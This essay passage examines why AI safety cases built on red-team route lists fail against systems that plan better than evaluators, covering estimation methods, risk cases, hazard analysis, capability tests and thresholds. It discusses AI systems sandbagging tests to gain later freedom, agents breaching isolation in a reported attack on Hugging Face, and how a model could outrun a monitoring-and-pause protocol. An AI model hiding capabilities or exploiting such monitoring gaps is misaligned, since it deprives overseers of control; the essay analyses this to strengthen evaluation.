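Software testers use the same method. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a wildlife survey and each program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species. If a million inputs have produced 50 paths that appeared only once, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking a new path. If the remaining bugs all lie on unseen paths, this is also an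 upper estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a bug. A company can use these estimates to decide when further testing is no longer worth the cost.

### Why a better planner breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next find comes from the same source as the earlier ones, with the same probabilities. A million random inputs from one fuzzer are a good basis for predicting its next input, as are two hundred successes by a human red team for predicting that team's next success.

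Even a small departure from this assumption can make the estimates unreliable. Many modern fuzzers learn as they run by modifying inputs that have already reached new parts of the program. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the ordinary estimates are substantially too low for these tools. An engineer who trusted those estimates might stop testing too early, because reaching the intended level of safety could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. These fuzzers do no intelligent planning, but building on what had worked before was enough to make the estimates understate the risk.

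A planner better than the red team could violate the assumption much more. Suppose the developer blocks every route the red team found. A system that knows this will try only other routes, so if it succeeds, the chance that its route is new is 100%, not the estimated 6%.

The estimate would still be useful if evaluators knew how much more likely the planner could be than the red team to use any given unseen route. If it were at most three times as likely, the chance that its next success is new would be at most 3 × 6%, or 18%. If it could be 20 times as likely, the limit would be 120%, which rules out nothing. A route that the red team had no chance of thinking of, or would reject as nonsense, adds nothing to the 6%, so no multiple would cover it, however attractive it might be to a system that understands why it works.

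Evaluators therefore have to show that the red team searches about as well as the system before they can learn anything about the system from the estimate. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument needs that same premise, so evaluators can't use the estimate to establish it.

The red team also has no actual catastrophes to count, so it has to count successes in a simulation or plans that reviewers think would work. A simulation contains only the features somebody put in it, which is why the simulated circuits could never have become radios. Reviewers may reject a good plan because they don't understand it. Either way, some routes can't be counted even if the red team finds them.

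A high estimate is still useful as a warning that a list is incomplete, but a low one gives much weaker grounds for judging a system safe. If 80 of the 200 successes had used routes that appeared only once, the team should expect two in five of its own next successes to use new routes. That would show that its list was far from complete, without any assumptions about superhuman planning.

Evaluators can apply the same method to capabilities. Suppose the 200 successes used nine capabilities in total, and each capability appeared in at least five successes. Removing any one success would leave all nine on the list, so the estimated chance that the red team's next success needs a tenth is zero, even though the chance of a new route is 6%. That would be evidence that new routes tend to reuse known capabilities, at least when people like the red team are looking for them. But the system might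 still have enough of the nine for an untried combination, like {b, c, e} in the lettered example.

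## What evaluators do about routes they have not thought of

Evaluators know their lists are incomplete, and they have several methods for dealing with the gaps. For each method, the table shows what evaluators assume and how a system that plans better than they do could defeat it.

| Remedy | What it assumes | How a better planner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to keep looking for unlisted risks | Signs of a new risk appear before the harm does | It uses a route before anyone has seen a sign of it |
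| A written completeness claim, open to outside critics | The critics would notice the gap | It uses a route the critics also missed |
| Hazards derived from a model of the system | The model includes every connection that matters | It uses a connection missing from the model |
| Tests of planning ability | The tests reveal how well the system plans, and the red team finds the routes it would find | It hides its ability, or searches in different places |
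| A margin of safety | Unknown routes demand about as much as known ones | It finds a route that demands less |
| A limit on general capability | No system below the limit can complete any route | It is already above the limit |

### Clauses for unlisted risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk that the company tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In a section headed "Unknown unknowns", OpenAI wrote that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to keep checking whether it needed another category, partly by following new research and watching for misuse of its products.

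OpenAI described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it "could reasonably envision". This resembles a hitting set for the routes OpenAI had envisioned. Its promise to keep looking was meant to cover the routes it had not.

A promise to add new risks to the list as they are discovered works best for risks that give some warning. People who discover a harmful use for a chatbot often leave traces in its logs, and a company that notices the traces can add a category and write tests for it. But a planner that needs to succeed only once has no reason to try its route on a small scale first, where people might see it.

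The framework that replaced this one in April 2025 contains no search for unknown unknowns. OpenAI says it will review its categories periodically and when it learns something significant. It also added research categories for risks that don't yet meet its criteria for tracking, but these include only risks that someone has already named. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it thought the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The change log includes the persuasion decision but omits the end of the search for unknown unknowns. The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the log was incomplete.

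The 2025 framework also limits what OpenAI must show about its safeguards, which have to deal with "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. The limit is understandable, because no company can build a safeguard against a specific route it doesn't know about. But it also means that a model can satisfy the framework without anyone having considered what unknown routes might require.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than its current framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI described changes to monitoring, alignment training and the isolation of its research systems, but did not mention bringing back a search for unlisted risks.

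The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks and requires companies that sign it to search for others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company meets the Code and a California law, describes consulting its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. OpenAI ends up with the same four risks that the Code names: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

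If a company's search adds nothing to its list of dangerous capabilities, there may have been nothing else serious enough to add, or the search may have been too narrow. OpenAI defines systemic risks to include those that are "foreseeable and material", and a search for foreseeable risks is unlikely to find a route that its evaluators couldn't foresee. A regulator can check whether a company has searched, but would need to do its own search to judge how much the company missed.

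### Completeness as a claim that critics can attack

In a safety case, a developer can state the assumption that its list is complete as a separate claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine an inability argument about cyberattacks that rests on two claims. One is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

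Every attack is either conventional or novel, so dividing attacks this way leaves none out. The "novel attacks" category is like the "all other problems" branch in the fault tree for a car that won't start. Naming the unknown attacks doesn't make it easier to show that the system can't carry one out, but it lets readers see how much of the argument depends on showing this.

Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of such an argument. Their example was a small fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If the developer is 99.3% confident in six parts but only 80% confident that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, confidence in the fragment is 0.993^6 × 0.8, or about 77%. Certainty about the other six parts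 would raise it only to 80%.

Barrett and colleagues note that the result could improve if a developer had several different arguments for the same claim. A developer could also make a weaker claim, such as that the chance of harm above a given amount is below a stated percentage. That claim would be easier to defend if anyone had a good way to estimate how much unknown routes add to that chance.

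Barrett and colleagues call a doubt that could undermine a safety case a *defeater*, and they provide a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments about cyber misuse. A checklist helps reviewers catch known kinds of mistake, so it has the same weakness as a list of routes. Barrett and colleagues also want challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws in its reasoning.

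They suggest that developers prioritize doubts by how much each would weaken the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. A doubt about completeness could seriously weaken the argument and may well be right, but it may also take more work to resolve than any other, so a developer could justify repeatedly postponing it.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read each safety case alongside a *risk case*, the opposing argument that the system could cause unacceptable harm. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that people would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice.

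Under this proposal, independent experts would write the risk case and argue with the developer over several rounds, partly in person, as experts do at US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to pay for competent red teams, so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

Critics writing a risk case can look for a counterexample to a claim about every route, or they can challenge the evidence for the claim. They might show that the red team had too little time, knew too little chemistry, or was repeatedly surprised by the system's solutions to other problems. Challenging the evidence becomes more useful as planners improve, because the critics don't have to think of the route themselves.

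A regulator can't reject every system over a doubt without an example, but if a system has already surprised its red team, the regulator has more specific evidence to weigh.

Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after a system is approved, and regulators to revoke the approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. This would help if users gradually discovered ways around the system's safeguards, but it would do little if the first new evidence was a catastrophe.

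### Deriving hazards from a model of the system

Engineers can also look for hazards by studying how a system works, without recalling or imagining accidents. Clymer and colleagues base their framework for a whole safety case on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail. Developers would first consider what each group of AI models and its supporting software could do alone, then what harms several groups could cause only by interacting. The second step might have led someone to ask what hundreds of OpenAI's agents could do together, even if nobody had predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

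*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, which Leveson developed, pays more attention to control. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands that controllers give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or end it too early or too late.
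4. Work out what could cause each of these.

We can try this on the pause command in the monitoring that OpenAI described in August 2026. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity by a model. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

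| How the pause could be unsafe | A possible cause |
|---|---|
| Nobody orders it when they should | The monitors don't recognise the activity as worrying |
| Someone orders it when it does harm | It also stops a program that was containing the problem |
| Someone orders it too late | The model needs ten minutes, and the alert and review take an hour |
| Someone lifts it too early | Staff fix one flaw and miss another |

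The third row applies to any harm that takes less than an hour, including harms nobody has thought of. An analyst can find this weakness without knowing the model's goal or how it would pursue it.

But a person still has to draw the diagram. OpenAI's staff believed that their agents were isolated from one another, so a diagram drawn before the Hugging Face incident would probably have shown no line between them. The soldering iron that kept some of Layzell's circuits running would not have been on a diagram either. A better planner can look for such connections, and each one it finds gives it a route the analysis did not cover.

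STPA helps people find ways in which control could fail. It doesn't identify the capabilities that every route requires, as an inability argument must, so it is more useful for designing safeguards than for showing that a system is harmless without them.

### Testing whether the system can out-plan the red team

Evaluators can miss fewer routes by searching better, but the inability argument also depends on the red team searching about as well as the AI system would. Clymer and colleagues propose showing this by testing the system's planning. This is the most direct answer to the objection about smarter planners, but they give it only two sentences.

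Evaluators reason that a route too hard for the red team to find is probably also too hard for a system that plans worse than the red team. Such routes may exist, but the list only needs to cover routes this particular system could think of, and evaluators can run tests on the system.

This argument is convincing for a chatbot that loses its place after a few steps. As systems approach the red team's level of skill, the argument depends more on whether they would find the same routes as the red team.

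Suppose there are ten routes that would work. The red team has a 60% chance of finding each one and the system has a 30% chance, all independently. For any given route, the chance that the system finds it and the red team misses it is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. So a system half as likely as the red team to find each route would probably still find one the red team had missed.

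The answer changes if people and AI systems find the same things easy. If the system can find only routes that the red team has already found, the chance that it finds one the red team missed is zero, even though its score for each route could be the same as before. A test that shows only that the red team plans better than the system can't distinguish these cases. There is some reason to expect that the overlap is incomplete, because the algorithm that turned Layzell's circuits into radios did no planning and still surprised him.

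Evaluators could try to measure how much a red team's plans overlap with an AI system's. They could give both the same harmless goals in a realistic simulation, have each write down as many plans as it can without seeing the other's, and count the working plans that only the system found. If the system rarely found any, the red team would have better grounds for saying that it searches about as well as the system. The result might not carry over to dangerous goals, because the red team may know more or less about those.

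The thresholds in OpenAI's 2023 framework suggest a second kind of test. A model could reach the High level for cybersecurity by carrying out an attack when given a detailed strategy. It could reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out a novel strategy when given only a broad goal. An evaluator who tries both versions of a task can partly separate the model's ability to plan from its ability to execute.

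| With a detailed plan | With only the goal | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The system can't carry out this plan, but it might still plan well |
| Succeeds | Fails | Planning seems to be what holds it back, though a person could supply the plan |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The system can do the task, so there is no inability argument here |
| Fails | Succeeds | The system found a way that the people who wrote the plan had missed |

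If a system succeeds when given a plan but fails without one, the result supports the red-team premise, as a developer would want. It also supports the argument that the system could not do the task alone, but not that it could not do it while working with a skilled criminal. If the system fails with the plan but succeeds without it, that would be direct evidence that people's list of routes was incomplete. A few such results should worry evaluators more than many ordinary failures reassure them.

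All these tests depend on the system trying its best. Clymer and colleagues warn that advanced systems might deliberately hide what they can do. This is a particular problem for tests of planning, because failing a test now to gain more freedom later is itself a plan, so the systems the test is supposed to catch are the most likely to deceive the evaluators. OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome this behaviour, or for a cautious estimate of how well the model would have done if it had tried. If that estimate is above the red team's own level, the argument fails.

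Evaluators could also improve the red team by giving it AI systems of its own. Barrett and colleagues already use language models in place of human experts to estimate probabilities for a safety case. A red team with a capable AI planner would find routes that people alone would miss. But the evaluators would have to trust the planner to report its best ideas, and they might have to rely on its explanation of facts they don't know to find out whether an idea works. Their case for safety would then depend on whether they can trust AI advisers.

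### What tests of long tasks can show

Evaluators often measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, in hours of work for a skilled person. A system with a time horizon of four hours completes half of the tasks that take such a person four hours. This measure is useful evidence because any long plan requires a system to keep track of its goal and recover from mistakes. A system that usually fails at one-hour tasks is unlikely to be able to run a secret project for months.

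The evaluators choose the task and decide what counts as success, so a system can do well by finishing a familiar kind of job, such as a software project, without finding a route its evaluators had not imagined. A system could also be good at finding such routes but bad at long projects, which would matter if one of the routes were short.

The 50% standard also misses rare successes. Suppose a system completes four-hour tasks half the time and has the same chance of failing in every hour. Its chance of completing a 40-hour task is then 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is about 62%. People would probably notice something during hundreds of failures, unless the failures looked like ordinary mistakes.

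On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

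OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. This is close to one of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical. The other is to devise and carry out novel attack strategies when given only a broad goal. The designation is therefore strong evidence that Astra can do long, expert work by itself, but weaker evidence about how well it chooses a strategy.

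Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about, and a red team can't list attacks that depend on such flaws. This still undermines the claim that a red team can keep up with the system in this field. OpenAI's list of capabilities worked better here than a list of attacks would have, because its Critical threshold had included the ability to find unknown flaws since 2023. OpenAI did not have to predict any particular attack to know that the threshold mattered.

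### Margins of safety and general thresholds

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers measure how far a system is from being dangerous, using parts of a dangerous task or easier versions of it. If a system can manage only an easy hacking exercise, the margin of safety is the gap between that exercise and a real attack that the system carries out alone. A wide margin also allows for improvements to the system after the tests. They consider the early model GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even there they think it is hard to rule out that better software around it would make it dangerous.

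A margin calculated from known routes may not hold for a route nobody has thought of. Suppose the hardest step of every known route would take an expert 40 hours, and the system can reliably complete tasks of up to two hours. If that limit doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours after a little over four doublings, or about 17 months, so the developer has some time to prepare. But if someone finds a route made entirely of two-hour steps, the system may be able to take it today.

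OpenAI treats some models as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that they have. This makes it less likely to clear a model by mistake because a test was weak. OpenAI also regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it, so a model's failure on a test doesn't by itself show that it lacks the capability. Neither precaution applies to a capability for which OpenAI has no threshold.

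Evaluators can set a general threshold without naming a specific dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control, based on how well models carry out complex work, how independently they operate and how well they deceive.

| Tier | General ability | Ability to deceive | Could human experts search for routes as well as the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
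| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of experts | Deceives in narrow cases when strongly prompted | Probably |
| 2 | About equal to an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection in many kinds of test | Uncertain |
| 3 | Better than the best experts at most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion | Probably not |

The last column is an inference from OpenAI's descriptions, which are about completing projects, not finding routes to a catastrophe. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Still, they are better suited to unforeseen routes than a list of dangerous skills, because they at least describe how the model compares with the people searching for those routes.

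A developer could set a general threshold and clear only models that are well below expert level at everything. It would then have strong grounds for thinking that these models couldn't out-plan its red team, but it would have to withhold many of the models that customers most want, including some that might never have been dangerous. A list of specific dangerous capabilities lets developers release models that are excellent at harmless work, but it assumes that evaluators know which work is harmless.

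### Where developers still rely on inability

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. It expected that it would soon be unable to rely on those limitations. Clymer and colleagues had predicted the same change a year earlier. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as strong on practicality and on the confidence they could provide, but weak on scalability, because very useful systems would probably have some of those capabilities.

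OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is safe because it lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Developers in this position can instead argue that the system is safe because of restrictions on it, such as the sandboxes, monitoring and blocking safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

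A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks the capabilities for one threshold may still be able to argue this for the next. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic therefore needs safeguards against the harms covered by CB-1, while for those covered by CB-2 it still relies at least partly on what the model can't do. OpenAI's biological thresholds are similar. A model reaches High if it can help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and it can reach Critical by helping an expert develop a dangerous new one.

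As models pass the lower thresholds, the remaining claims about what they can't do are increasingly about novel threats. These are the hardest to support with a list. Evaluators can test whether a model knows the steps for making a known weapon, but they can't write down the steps for one that nobody has designed. They have to test broader skills instead, such as planning experiments and solving unfamiliar problems in biology, and many capable models will have those skills.

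OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company argue more broadly that a model with bad goals lacks the ability to carry out harmful tasks by itself, and support this with tests of long-range autonomy. This argument covers many plans that nobody has imagined, but it will be very hard to defend for a model in tier 2 of OpenAI's own scale, because such a model can do long and complex work about as well as an expert.
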